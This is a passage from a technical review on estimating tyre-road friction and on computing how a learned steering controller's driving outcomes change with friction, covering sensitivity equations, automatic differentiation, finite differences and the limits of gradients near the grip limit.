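Harder braking gave much better estimates. During gentle braking, the estimator never identified the dry road because it interpreted the small forces as low friction. Lex likewise found that low accelerations were not enough to identify the high-friction side in the test with different surfaces on the left and right. An average error also doesn't show brief failures, such as in the hard braking test, where the error reached 0.70 to 0.75 just after the car crossed onto the ice. These tests covered only straight-line driving, and the car needed a satellite-supported motion sensor to measure its speed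 precisely enough.

A friction estimate that is too low makes a car slow down unnecessarily, and one that is too high can put it off the road. It is therefore important to choose how an estimator behaves when it has no useful evidence. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* explains that estimates can drift during gentle driving because noise keeps changing them. Some filters prevent this by ignoring a tyre whose slip is too small to distinguish from noise. The controller then keeps using an old estimate, which may be for a different surface.

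Fichtinger (2024), in *Pneumatic tire aquaplaning detection*, notes that manoeuvres in public traffic rarely load the tyres enough for these methods. One remedy is to load them deliberately, which Fichtinger (2023) did by adding small periodic drive forces in an all-wheel-drive car while keeping the speed or acceleration the driver wanted. In simulation and vehicle tests, this reliably revealed changes in the initial slope of the tyre's force curve. Based on Svendenius's figures, the slope would distinguish ice and snow from dry asphalt, but would be poor at distinguishing wet asphalt from dry.

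A car can also receive an estimate from cars that drove the same road earlier. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* takes a recorded drive, keeps only the moments of high slip and fits a curve of friction against distance. In simulation, this method was more accurate than common methods that run during the drive. Such a map could warn the next car before it reaches a slippery bend, but only if an earlier car came close to its grip limit there and the surface has not changed since.

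### Building vehicle physics into the network

A network can have the equations of the car and its tyres built in, so training has to find only the unknown parts. *Physics Embedded Neural Network Vehicle Model and Applications in Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2022) describes a network that takes 0.4 seconds of history and outputs the parameters of the Magic Formula for the front and rear tyres. Fixed equations then turn these parameters into tyre forces and the car's next motion. The error in sideways velocity was 0.013 m/s on friction values absent from the training data, compared with 0.027 m/s for a plain network given the same history.

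Another version of the controller divides the estimated rear sideways force by the rear slip angle and lowers the target speed from 40 km/h when the ratio becomes small. The table shows how many of ten laps each controller completed on a simulated circle of 20 m radius.

| μ | Plain network | With physics | With physics and slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
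| 0.45 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Following the circle at 40 km/h requires μ = 0.63, so every car in this table had to slow down or run wide. At μ = 0.4, a car could still follow it at 32 km/h. The failures at μ = 0.4 occurred even though the training data included that value, and they were probably due more to the speeds the controllers set than to a physical limit.

Other recent studies used data from full-size race cars. *Verifying Physics-Informed Neural Network Fidelity using Classical Fisher Information* (2026) describes Deep Dynamics, a network that estimates unknown coefficients of a physical car model from a history of 15 time steps. It was trained on about nine minutes of driving by an autonomous Indy car and validated against seven minutes of recordings from a different track. The network did not drive the car.

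Built-in physics also reduces the training data a network needs. When Piccinini and colleagues trained on a single sector of one lap, their structured steering network still had a typical error of 0.10 degrees on the second lap, while the general-purpose network's error rose from 0.22 to 0.33 degrees.

Jank, Piccinini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical and Learning-Based Approaches for Feedforward Steering Control in Autonomous Racing*, then tested the structured network in closed loop in a detailed simulator of the race car. On a recorded lap, it and a second learned controller had reduced the steering error by about 39 and 40 percent relative to the racing team's formula. In the simulator, however, both took 58.2 seconds per lap, compared with 57.9 for the team's formula and 57.7 for a new formula with four fitted coefficients. The formulas steered too much under braking,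 so the car turned in earlier and cut the corners, which was faster and more stable. Retraining the learned controllers on the new laps shortened their lap times by about 0.15 seconds, but they remained slower than both formulas. A small steering error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a controller will drive well, even when friction does not change.

A physical model can also keep learning during the drive. Li, Huang and Li (2026), in *SPLIT*, fixed a car's mass, yaw inertia and dimensions through calibration and used a statistical model to correct errors in the tyre forces. This improved prediction and control in simulation and on a real vehicle. Where the statistical model has no data, its correction shrinks towards zero, leaving the original physical model. That default is sensible on familiar surfaces, but a tyre model calibrated on dry asphalt will predict too much force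 when the car first meets ice.

### A sudden icy patch

A controller that uses a short history of motion adapts without a friction estimate, but it may still need one, because whether it adapts in time depends on how much grip remains. Suppose friction drops from 1.0 under all four tyres at once while the car is on the 80 m bend at 20 m/s.

If μ falls to 0.6, the tyres at their old slip angle supply about 4.3 m/s² of the required 5 m/s². Even if the controller does not respond for half a second, the car drifts outwards by only about 9 cm. By then, most or all of a history lasting 0.4 to 0.6 seconds comes from the new surface. The controller can use this history to increase the slip angle by the necessary 0.6 degrees, and the car stays in its lane.

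If μ falls to 0.2, no steering command can keep the car on the bend, and it leaves its lane after about 0.75 seconds, as in the first section. By then, a 0.4-second motion history contains only data from the ice, but the car is still much too fast. Slowing from 20 to 12.5 m/s on the ice would take at least 62 m, even if all the grip went into braking. On the asphalt before the ice, the same reduction in speed would take about 12 m. The car therefore needs the warning while it is still on the asphalt. Its recent motion cannot provide that warning because the tyres have not yet touched the ice, but a camera or a shared friction map could.

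Simulations of smaller drops in friction are consistent with this. Beerwerth and colleagues found that prediction errors relative to a controller with data from the correct surface were largest when friction changed and when manoeuvres began. Kim, Lee and Lee lowered μ from 1.0 to 0.4 at the entry to a sharp corner. Their physics-based network applied a large steering angle and the car failed to take the corner, while the version that reduced its target speed completed ten laps. That car had a top speed of 40 km/h and, at μ = 0.4, twice the grip it would have on ice with μ = 0.2.

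With a very short patch of ice, the problem instead comes when the car leaves it. The car crosses 5 m of ice in a quarter of a second and drifts only about 10 cm, but if the controller has added steering angle in the meantime, the front tyres regain grip at a large slip angle and pull the car sharply into the bend. At that moment, more than half of the data in a 0.4-second history still comes from the ice.

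## Computing how a driving outcome changes with friction

A computer can use a model of the car, its tyres and its controller to calculate how much the result of a drive would change if friction were slightly higher or lower. This rate of change is a derivative, and its value depends on exactly what the engineer asks the computer to calculate.

### The parts of a gradient query

A gradient query is a request for the derivative of a chosen outcome with respect to chosen parameters at one stated scenario. It has five parts:

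- The scenario is the road, the speed, the car's starting state and the friction value at which to take the derivative.
- The controller has fixed weights and includes any program that estimates friction for it.
- The parameter can be one friction coefficient for the whole road, or a separate one for each axle or each metre of road.
- The outcome is a single number calculated from the drive, such as the safety margin in metres.
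- The time horizon is the length of the simulated drive.

For example, an engineer could compute how far a small change in μ would shift the car's position after 2 seconds on the 80 m bend, at 20 m/s and μ = 0.6. The result would differ with another controller or a longer horizon, so a sensitivity is hard to interpret without these details.

### The closed-loop sensitivity equation

Let x be the state of the car (its position, heading, sideways velocity and yaw rate), u the steering command and π the controller, so that u = π(x). The car then moves according to ẋ = f(x, π(x), μ), where f contains the vehicle equations and the tyre model. Write s = ∂x/∂μ for the sensitivity of the state. Differentiating both sides with respect to μ, and swapping the order of the two derivatives on the left, gives

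$$\dot s = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}\right)s + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu}, \qquad s(0) = 0$$

The last term, ∂f/∂μ, is the direct effect of friction on the tyre forces. The derivative ∂f/∂x describes how a car already slightly off course continues to move, and the product (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x) describes how the controller responds to the deviation. For a neural network, ∂π/∂x is the derivative of the output with respect to the inputs, which ordinary machine-learning software can compute.

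The sensitivity starts at zero because changing the friction does not change the car's starting state. Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations*, note an exception when the starting state depends on the parameter. This happens if the simulation begins with the car settled in the bend, because the settled slip angle depends on μ. The derivation also requires f and π to have continuous derivatives near the simulated drive. The brush model meets this condition, but the linear tyre with a hard cap does not.

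A small example shows how much the controller matters. Treat the car as a single tyre with a stiffness of 20F_z per radian, as in the earlier tables, and let the controller set the slip angle α directly. If e is the car's distance outside its intended line, then ë = v²/R − F/m, with F from the brush formula. Suppose the controller starts from the slip angle that holds the bend and adds 0.1 radians for each metre of e and 0.05 radians for each metre per second of ė. Since F_z = mg, the sensitivity of e obeys

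$$\ddot s_e = -\frac{g}{F_z}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha}\,(0.1\,s_e + 0.05\,\dot s_e) + \frac{\partial F}{\partial \mu}\right]$$

At μ = 0.6, ∂F/∂α is 5.7F_z per radian and ∂F/∂μ is 0.45F_z. After 2 seconds, s_e is −0.86 m per unit of μ, so lowering μ by 0.01 moves the car outwards by about 9 mm. If the slip angle stayed fixed, s_e would be −8.9 m per unit, and the same drop in μ would move the car about 9 cm. Replaying recorded commands without letting the controller respond would therefore overstate the effect about tenfold.

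Many of the controllers in the previous section have memory, so their command depends on more than the current state. Teimoorzadeh, Pretto and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nonprehensile Object Transport with Quadruped Robots*, handle this for a four-legged robot that carries a loose object on its back. They give the controller's internal state ξ a sensitivity of its own. If ξ̇ = q(ξ, x) and u = h(ξ, x), then

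$$\dot s_\xi = \frac{\partial q}{\partial x}s + \frac{\partial q}{\partial \xi}s_\xi, \qquad \frac{\partial u}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}s + \frac{\partial h}{\partial \xi}s_\xi$$

and the second expression replaces (∂π/∂x)s in the main equation. For a network that receives the last 0.4 seconds of motion, ξ is simply the stored list of recent measurements.

A controller that observes friction adds one more term. With u = π(x, μ), the equation becomes

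$$\dot s = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}\right)s + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \mu}$$

In the example, a controller that received the exact friction value could choose the right slip angle from the start. The new term would then cancel ∂f/∂μ, and the sensitivity would stay at zero. In practice the controller receives an estimate μ̂, and ∂π/∂μ becomes (∂π/∂μ̂)(dμ̂/dμ). If the estimate changes by only half as much as the friction, half of the sensitivity remains. During gentle driving, the car's motion contains almost no information about friction, so dμ̂/dμ is close to zero and the extra term nearly disappears.

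### Forward mode, reverse mode and finite differences

Forward-mode automatic differentiation solves the sensitivity equation alongside the car's equations, without anyone deriving formulas by hand. The program stores each number with its derivative with respect to μ, and every operation updates both. For example, multiplying a (with derivative a′) by b (with derivative b′) gives ab with derivative ab′ + a′b. One run yields the derivatives of all outcomes with respect to one parameter. *Differentiable astrophysics at scale* (2026) puts the computation for p parameters at roughly 1 + p times that of the plain simulation.

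Reverse mode works backwards from the outcome. Suppose the simulation advances in N steps, x_{j+1} = Φ(x_j, μ_j), and the outcome Q depends on the final state. Then

$$\lambda_N = \left(\frac{\partial Q}{\partial x_N}\right)^{\!T}, \qquad \lambda_j = \left(\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_j}\right)^{\!T}\lambda_{j+1}, \qquad \frac{dQ}{d\mu_j} = \lambda_{j+1}^T\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \mu_j}$$

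The adjoint vector λ_j measures how much a small shift in the state at step j would change the outcome. One backward pass gives the derivative of one outcome with respect to the friction at every step. If the whole road has the same friction μ, the derivative with respect to μ is the sum of these per-step derivatives.

The separate values show where friction matters. In the example at μ = 0.6, the car's position at a given moment depends most on the friction about half a second, or 10 m, earlier. Friction 40 m earlier has about a tenth of that influence, and its effect has the opposite sign because the controller has since overcorrected.

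Finite differences need only repeated simulations, so they work without access to the simulator's internals. The centred version simulates the drive at friction coefficients μ + ε and μ − ε and divides the difference in outcome by 2ε. Each additional parameter needs two more runs.

The table gives the approximate amount of computation each method needs, expressed as an equivalent number of plain simulations. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) measured the reverse-mode figure on a model of cars following each other, so the figure could differ for a steering simulator.

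| Method | 1 parameter | 100 parameters | One calculation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward mode | 2 | 101 | All outcomes |
| Reverse mode | 4 | 4 | One outcome |
| One-sided finite differences | 2 | 101 | All outcomes |
| Centred finite differences | 2 | 200 | All outcomes |

Forward mode is usually the best choice for a single friction coefficient, particularly when an engineer wants several outcomes from the same drive. *The Discrete Adjoint Method* (2020) compares forward and reverse mode by the number of equations to integrate. With n state variables and p parameters, forward mode requires n + np equations and reverse mode requires 2n + p. For a model with five state variables and one parameter, forward mode requires 10 equations and reverse mode 11. If each of 100 stretches of road has its own friction value, the counts are 505 and 110.

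The drawback of reverse mode is its memory use. It uses the states of the forward run in reverse order, so the program must store them or compute them again. A 10-second drive in steps of 0.002 seconds has 5,000 states. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), storage can grow in proportion to the number of operations in the program. Developers accept this memory use when they train a controller because training requires the derivative of one error with respect to every weight in the network.

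### The calculation in steps

With forward mode, the whole procedure is short:

1. Fix the five parts of the query and start the simulation with s = 0.
2. At each time step, calculate the derivatives of the vehicle model and the controller at the current state, and use them to advance s along with x.
3. Convert the result to the chosen outcome with dQ/dμ = (∂Q/∂x)s + ∂Q/∂μ. For the lane margin, find the moment when the car is closest to the lane edge. The derivative of the margin is −s_e at that moment if the car is outside the centre line, and +s_e if it is inside.
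4. Run the simulation again at μ + ε and μ − ε, with everything else identical (including any random numbers), and calculate the centred difference.
5. Repeat step 4 with several values of ε. The estimates should settle on the derivative from step 3 over a range of step sizes.
6. Report the derivative together with the outcome itself, the units and the query.

The choice of ε matters because large steps include the curvature of the function and tiny steps amplify numerical error. Sapienza and colleagues describe this as the step-size dilemma. In the example at μ = 0.6, the exact sensitivity of the car's settled position is −0.80 m per unit of μ. Finite differences give the following:

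| Friction values compared | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.65 | −0.90 m |
| 0.59 and 0.61 | −0.80 m |
| 0.60 and 0.61 | −0.75 m |

If each simulated position also had a numerical error of up to 0.01 mm, a centred difference with ε = 0.00001 could be wrong by 1 m per unit, which is more than the derivative itself.

If the estimates converge to a value different from the one in step 3, the cause is usually a programming error, often a quantity that the program treats as constant although it depends on μ. In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of finite-difference check on a driving system that they trained through a vehicle model, but they checked derivatives with respect to commands, not friction.

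### Which outcome to differentiate

Feedback can hide the effect of friction on the outcome that engineers look at first. Suppose a slippery road would push the car d metres off its path if the controller did nothing. The controller applies k units of steering per metre of error, and each unit of steering moves the car back by G metres. The remaining error e and the steering effort u are then

$$e = d - Gke = \frac{d}{1 + kG}, \qquad u = ke = \frac{kd}{1 + kG}$$

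With G = 1 and k = 9, the error is 0.10d and the steering effort is 0.90d. Raising k to 99 cuts the error to 0.01d but increases the effort to 0.99d. As the controller gets stronger, the path looks almost unaffected by the disturbance, while the steering effort approaches d/G, the full amount needed to cancel it. This effort grows with d.

On the bend, that effort uses up grip. The table shows how the example car's settled state changes when μ falls by 0.01, calculated from the derivative at each friction value.

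| μ | Grip in use | Shift outwards | Added slip angle | Rise in grip use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51% | 0.9 mm | 0.005° | 0.5 points |
| 0.8 | 64% | 2.0 mm | 0.011° | 0.8 points |
| 0.6 | 85% | 8.0 mm | 0.046° | 1.4 points |
| 0.52 | 98% | 56 mm | 0.32° | 1.9 points |

If a controller reacted ten times as strongly to the car's position, the values in the third column would be a tenth as large and the last two columns would stay the same. At μ = 0.6, the car's path would shift by less than a millimetre, even though the tyres would have only 15 percent of their grip left.

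This example holds G fixed, but on a real tyre G shrinks as the tyre nears its friction limit. Based on the slopes of the brush curve, if 1 + kG is 10 at μ = 1.0, it falls to about 5 at μ = 0.6 and about 2 at μ = 0.52. The path error starts to grow only when little grip remains, so an engineer should check unused tyre force as well as path error.

Gulisano, Masoni and Gabiccini (2026), in *Parsimonious disturbance-aware minimum-time planning with parametric uncertainty*, use a suitable measure that also covers braking. Their axle saturation ratio is

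$$S = \frac{(F_x/\mu_x)^2 + (F_y/\mu_y)^2}{F_z^2}$$

where μ_x and μ_y are the friction coefficients in the forward and sideways directions. It is 0 when the axle carries no horizontal force and 1 at the friction limit. When the two coefficients are equal, it is the square of grip utilisation, so on the bend it is 0.26 at μ = 1.0 and 0.72 at μ = 0.6.

Gulisano and colleagues also explain why low sensitivity is a poor substitute for a margin. They plan the fastest way round a racetrack, and that plan lies on the friction limit, so penalising sensitivity would only move it along the limit without leaving any margin. They instead lower the permitted saturation by an amount calculated from its gradient and the uncertainty in the car's parameters. In 1,000 simulated runs per plan, the resulting plans failed less often but were moderately slower. The study varied the yaw inertia, the position of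 the centre of mass and the aerodynamic drag, but kept friction fixed at 1.15.

Teimoorzadeh and colleagues combine both ideas and include friction among the uncertain parameters. Their planner searches for motions with low state sensitivity and uses the sensitivity of the contact forces to keep those forces within the friction limit. In tests, the object slid about 50 percent less than when the robot kept it at a fixed orientation, and about 30 percent less than on a straight-line motion. The tests varied the object's mass properties, so they are weaker evidence about friction.

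It also matters when the engineer measures the outcome. *Safe Optimal Control under Parametric Uncertainties* (2020) differentiates the safety constraint and concentrates on the parts of a trajectory that come close to violating it. For a steering controller, this would mean looking at the tightest part of the bend and ignoring changes on the straight, where the tyres have plenty of grip. The outcome should also vary smoothly. *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation* (2024) found the yes-or-no measures of collision and leaving the road in the driving simulator Waymax problematic for this reason.

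### Differentiable vehicle models

Several groups have built differentiable vehicle models, mostly to fit parameters or train controllers. *Model Identification and Control of a Low-Cost Wheeled Mobile Robot* (2020) differentiates the error of a simulated path with respect to the friction at each of a robot's four wheels to fit those friction values. The fitted values changed with the wheel commands, so the paper uses a small neural network to predict friction from the commands. This dependence suggests that the fitted values probably also compensate for other errors in the model.

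Gonultas, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *System Identification and Control of Front-Steered Ackermann Vehicles through Differentiable Physics*, extended that approach to cars with front-wheel steering. Their simulator can return derivatives with respect to its physical parameters and control inputs. They used it to estimate the distances from a 3.1 kg model car's centre of mass to its two axles and the stiffness coefficients of its front and rear tyres. The fit converged in far fewer iterations with gradients than without them.

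Friction appears in the equations but is fixed at 1.0489. It only scales tyre stiffness, and the tyre force has no upper limit. Computing how the outcome changes with μ would therefore only measure the effect of changing stiffness. On the 80 m bend at μ = 1.0, the result would be about four times the brush model's value, and a car with these tyres would hold the bend even on ice.

Gonultas and colleagues also wrapped the tyres in tape to reduce their grip, expecting the fitted stiffness to fall clearly. The front coefficient fell from 5.91 to 5.11, but the rear one rose from 4.77 to 4.99. The car drove in circles at 1 m/s with the steering at its maximum. Given the car's dimensions, this produces a sideways acceleration of about 1.1 m/s², roughly a tenth of what the assumed grip allows. They suggest that driving closer to the limit would make the change easier to see. A controller based on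 the parameters for normal tyres kept the car in its lane about as well on the taped ones, which they attribute to the low speed and to feedback.

A newer model includes the friction limit. In *Differentiable Dynamics for Autonomous Micro-Mobility Navigation*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a differentiable brush model for bicycles, scooters and similar vehicles, with μ among its learnable parameters. They smoothed the transition to full sliding so that gradients exist throughout. This is close to what a friction query on a car would need, but they built the model to reproduce recorded paths and plan routes through crowds, and they note that their low-speed recordings contain little information about friction.

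*A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies friction limits to a learned steering controller. A neural network proposes ten successive pairs of front and rear steering angles. For each pair, an optimisation program finds the smallest correction that keeps the angles within the limits of the steering hardware, the friction limit of each tyre and a permitted range of yaw rate and sideslip (the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel). A single-track model with linear tyres then predicts the car's next state, which sets the limits for the next pair. If no command satisfies all the limits, the program may exceed those on tyre friction, sideslip and yaw rate at a high penalty.

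The layer differentiates the corrected commands with respect to the proposed commands and to its own settings, such as the share of tyre force to hold in reserve, so training can teach the network to propose commands that need less correction. These derivatives do not show how a driving outcome changes with friction, but the same mathematics could give ∂π/∂μ̂, the response of the command to the friction estimate. For their car, with 15 percent of tyre force held in reserve and a front wheel at its limit without braking, lowering the estimate by 0.01 would reduce the largest permitted steering angle by about 0.05 degrees. Where no friction limit is active, the response would be zero.

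Xiong and colleagues trained the controller on simulated drives with μ between 0.6 and 1.0 and tested it between 0.3 and 0.5. Its average path error was 2.3 cm, compared with 4.5 cm for a model predictive controller, but its largest sideslip angle was 2.7 degrees, compared with 1.1. The path error alone would not have shown this difference in sideslip, although they point out that a larger sideslip angle does not by itself prove that the car is unsafe. In a separate low-friction turn, the car briefly left the permitted handling range.

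None of these four projects used derivatives with respect to friction as evidence that a steering controller is safe. Xiong and colleagues come closest in purpose, since their layer enforces physical limits during driving. However, they state that it cannot provide strict safety guarantees because it uses a simplified vehicle model, relaxes its constraints and assumes that the car's state is available.

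## What a gradient cannot show

A correct gradient gives the direction and rate at which one outcome changes with friction, for one scenario in one model. It also ranks the parameters by their influence in that scenario. In the brush model of the 80 m bend at 20 m/s and μ = 1.0, losing 1 percent of the friction raises the slip angle the car needs by 0.3 percent, and losing 1 percent of the tyre stiffness raises it by 1 percent. If both quantities are uncertain by the same percentage, stiffness matters about three times as much as friction. But this ranking holds only near μ = 1.0. At μ = 0.6 friction matters slightly more than stiffness, and at μ = 0.52 it matters five times as much as stiffness.

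### Parameters that the simulator leaves out

Some simulators do not model friction. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator that starts from recorded traffic, so that developers can test how a car behaves among other road users. Its bicycle model takes a forward acceleration and a path curvature as commands, and changes the car's heading by the curvature times the distance travelled. A curvature of 1/80 per metre therefore takes the simulated car round the 80 m bend at any speed and on any surface.

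Waymax checks whether a motion is feasible, but it checks acceleration and curvature separately. The limits are 6 m/s² and 0.3 per metre, roughly the largest values that Fu and colleagues found in recorded driving. A motion at 20 m/s with a curvature of 0.3 per metre would pass the check, even though it means a sideways acceleration of 120 m/s², about twelve times gravity.

If an engineer added a friction coefficient to the scenario without changing these equations, every derivative with respect to it would be zero. *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation* reports that the derivatives of a car's future position with respect to traffic lights and road maps are all zero for the same reason: the motion equations do not contain them. Adding a tyre model solves this problem for friction, but not for anything the model omits, such as water depth or tyre temperature.

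Waymax's measures of collision and leaving the road pose a different problem. They are yes-or-no, so their derivatives are zero almost everywhere. *Dream to Drive* (Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues, 2025) replaced the collision test with a smooth one that represents each car as a two-dimensional bell curve and measures how much two curves overlap. Adding this measure to training lowered the share of time steps with a collision from 1.46 to 1.39 percent, but raised the average distance from the recorded path from 1.80 to 1.82 m.

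Nachkov and colleagues call the resulting training signal very sparse, which follows from their formula. The standard deviation of each curve is a fifth of the car's width, so two cars that just touch side by side have only 0.2 percent of the maximum overlap. If the cars are 1.8 m wide and 1 m apart, the overlap is less than a millionth of the maximum. A distance in metres, such as the lane margin M, is a better outcome for a safety question because it changes steadily long before contact.

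### Flat stretches

A derivative can also be zero in a simulator that includes friction. With the capped linear tyre on this bend, the derivative with respect to friction is zero at every friction value above 0.51. Below 0.51 the tyre is saturated, and the derivative with respect to steering is zero instead. A limit on the steering angle has a similar effect, because a slightly larger command changes nothing once the wheels reach the limit.

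Zero gradients stop a network from learning, so developers often work around them during training. Nachkov and colleagues trained one of their networks without clipping the commands, then restored the clipping for evaluation. Wang and colleagues changed only the backward calculation and left the simulated drive as it was. Their vehicle model includes saturating tyres and a friction factor, but it also has zero gradients where the car stands still or the pedal command is too small to have an effect. The program replaces the zero slope with 0.1 at two of the operations that cause this.

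Substitute slopes help the network learn to start and stop, but the resulting gradient is no longer the derivative of the simulated drive. Where the simulator's output is flat, a finite difference would still give zero. Anyone who uses such a simulator for a friction query should therefore remove the substitute slopes first.

For the query itself, it helps to report grip utilisation next to the gradient and to repeat the comparison with larger steps in μ. With the capped tyre, the loss of grip appears only when one of the two values compared is below 0.51, so comparing drives at μ = 0.55 and μ = 0.65 still gives a difference of zero.

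### Extrapolating from a dry road

The brush model has a nonzero gradient at μ = 1.0, but that gradient is a poor guide to what happens on a slippery road. If s(μ) is the slip that produces the required sideways force of 0.51F_z, then F(s(μ), μ) is constant, and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{ds}{d\mu} = -\frac{\partial F/\partial \mu}{\partial F/\partial s} = -\frac{3\theta^2 - 2\theta^3}{20\,(1-\theta)^2}$$

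where θ is the sliding fraction of the contact patch and 20F_z per radian is the tyre stiffness. At μ = 1.0, θ is 0.21 and the derivative is −0.115/12.4 = −0.0093 radians, or −0.53 degrees, per unit of μ. A fall from 1.0 to 0.51 should then add 0.49 × 0.53 = 0.26 degrees to the original 1.82, a rise of 14 percent.

At μ = 0.51 the whole patch has to slide, which happens at a slip angle of 3μF_z/C = 3 × 0.51/20 = 0.0765 radians, or 4.38 degrees. The slip angle therefore rises by a factor of 2.4. The last column of the table adds the second derivative at μ = 1.0, which is 1.63 degrees per unit of μ squared.

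| μ | Slip angle needed | Predicted from the gradient at μ = 1.0 | With the second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.97° | 1.92° | 1.96° |
| 0.6 | 2.41° | 2.03° | 2.16° |
| 0.52 | 3.26° | 2.07° | 2.26° |
| 0.51 | 4.38° | 2.08° | 2.27° |
| 0.2 | None is enough | 2.24° | 2.76° |

The bottom row is the most misleading. On ice, the gradient predicts an ordinary slip angle of 2.24 degrees, but no slip angle can keep the vehicle in the bend.

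The second derivative improves the prediction a little, but it is more useful as a warning. As friction falls from 1.0 to 0.51, it adds 0.20 degrees, nearly as much as the gradient's 0.26, so a straight line is clearly a bad approximation over that range. Adding third and higher derivatives would improve the prediction at 0.51 only slowly, and no number of them would give a meaningful answer below 0.51. For the capped tyre, all the derivatives are zero, so the second derivative can't serve as a warning.

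Calculating the gradient at several friction values works better than calculating it at only one. The needed slip angle changes by 0.53 degrees per unit of μ at 1.0, by 1.1 at 0.8, by 4.6 at 0.6 and by 32 at 0.52, so an engineer with all four figures can tell that the car is approaching a limit. The exact position of the limit is still hard to predict. Extrapolating from μ = 0.6 gives a slip angle of 2.8 degrees at μ = 0.51, well short of the true 4.4. The four points also do not rule out a sudden change between them. Ruling that out would take a guaranteed bound on the sensitivity over the whole interval.

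### Long drives

A simulator computes a drive in many small steps, and the effect of an early disturbance on the final state is a product with one factor for each step:

$$\frac{\partial x_N}{\partial x_k} = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_{N-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_{k+1}}\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_k}$$

A disturbance that grows by 5 percent a step is about 17,000 times larger after 200 steps (1.05²⁰⁰), while one that shrinks by 5 percent a step falls to 0.004 percent of its original size. In *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues traced failures in robot simulation, molecular physics and machine learning to this repeated multiplication, which produced gradients that were formally correct but of little use.

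Small disturbances shrink when a car follows its lane under good control, but growth of 5 percent a step is realistic when the rear tyres saturate. In the single-track model, a small rotation of the 1669 kg sedan at 20 m/s grows by about 6 percent every hundredth of a second if the steering is held fixed. This assumes saturated rear tyres, front tyres at half their initial stiffness, and a centre of mass midway between axles 2.7 m apart.

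The gradient of such a drive is valid only for very small changes. After growth by a factor of 17,000, a sideways shift of 0.05 mm would become 0.85 m, the whole lane margin. The growth actually slows once the car has turned far enough, but the gradient at the original drive does not reflect this.

The controller also affects how quickly gradients grow. Metz and colleagues tested a neural network that controlled a simulated four-legged robot, and its gradients grew exponentially with the length of the run. When they multiplied the network's initial weights by 0.01, the growth nearly disappeared. Two steering controllers could likewise have very different gradients in the same car on the same road.

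One common remedy is to cut the product after a fixed number of steps. Metz and colleagues could not train the robot with gradients through all 400 steps of a run, but they succeeded with shorter pieces whose length fell within a narrow range. The cut leaves out long-term effects, which matter here because friction changes the car's acceleration first and its position later. In the previous section's example at μ = 0.6, the sensitivity of the car's position after 2 seconds is −0.86 m per unit of μ, but counting only the friction of the last half second would give −0.33 m.

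Gradients can be large even over short runs. According to *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026), a single contact can change them sharply when a robot simulator models contact as stiffly as real deployment requires.

Another remedy is to limit the size of the gradient. Metz and colleagues found no limit that let their robot learn, but Lu and Chen (2026) made this approach work in *∇Mimic*, which trained a humanoid robot to imitate recorded human movements. They found that gradients exploded only in rare samples. In the update that stopped an older training method, one gradient out of 131,072 was 2.2 billion times the median, while the median had hardly changed. They therefore shortened every gradient longer than three times the median and kept its direction. Training collapsed without this limit. The limit and their other changes together let the robot reach a score in 5.3 minutes that had taken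 a leading rival method three hours.

In a safety assessment, however, shortening the largest gradients could hide the most important drives. In Lu and Chen's simulator, the extreme values came from states close to events such as two feet nearly touching, where a tiny change can have a large effect. On the road, a car that is about to spin may be extremely sensitive to friction. An engineer should examine such a drive before dismissing its large gradient as a numerical problem.

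Lu and Chen also compared the simulator's gradients with those of a neural network trained to predict the robot's motion. The two mostly agreed, but for the largest 0.1 percent of the simulator's gradients, the network's were typically about 40 percent as long, and some pointed the opposite way. A learned model of a car could well have the same weakness, and its gradients would then be least reliable close to the grip limit.

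Successful training also does not show that the gradients were accurate. Lu and Chen corrected the derivatives of motors at their force limit, which changed about a fifth of the gradients, but the robot learned no better.

### Switches and jumps

A car's dynamics switch at many points, such as when the steering motor reaches its maximum speed, an inner wheel lifts off the road, or stability control starts to brake a wheel. Some of these events change only the slope of the outcome, and the software returns the slope on one side of the change. Others make the outcome itself jump.

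Friction can affect when a switch occurs, and a gradient calculation may leave this effect out. Suppose stability control brakes the car at 4 m/s² once the yaw rate differs too much from the expected value, and a drop of 0.01 in μ makes the braking start 0.02 seconds earlier. At any given moment while the braking continues, the car is 0.08 m/s slower than it would have been without the drop. A gradient calculated with the switching time fixed omits this difference completely. Wang and colleagues' model omits such effects for its two discrete regimes, a wheel lock in first gear and a standstill under braking, because its backward calculation excludes the indicators that switch them on.

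The remedy is to compute the exact time of the event and differentiate that too. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues did this in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) for a simulated paddle that had to bounce a ball to a target. After training with the resulting gradients, the paddle still missed many of the balls, because the exact time of an impact doesn't show whether an impact will happen. Stability control has the same problem if it intervenes at μ = 0.57 and stays off at μ = 0.59. The gradients at those two values can both be small and correct even if the safety margin jumps by 20 cm between them.

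Finite differences can reveal a jump if the engineer happens to test close to it. For a jump of 20 cm, comparing friction values 0.02 apart gives an apparent sensitivity of about 10 m per unit of μ, and comparing values 0.002 apart gives about 100 m per unit. An estimate that keeps growing as the gap between the friction values shrinks is a strong sign of a jump.

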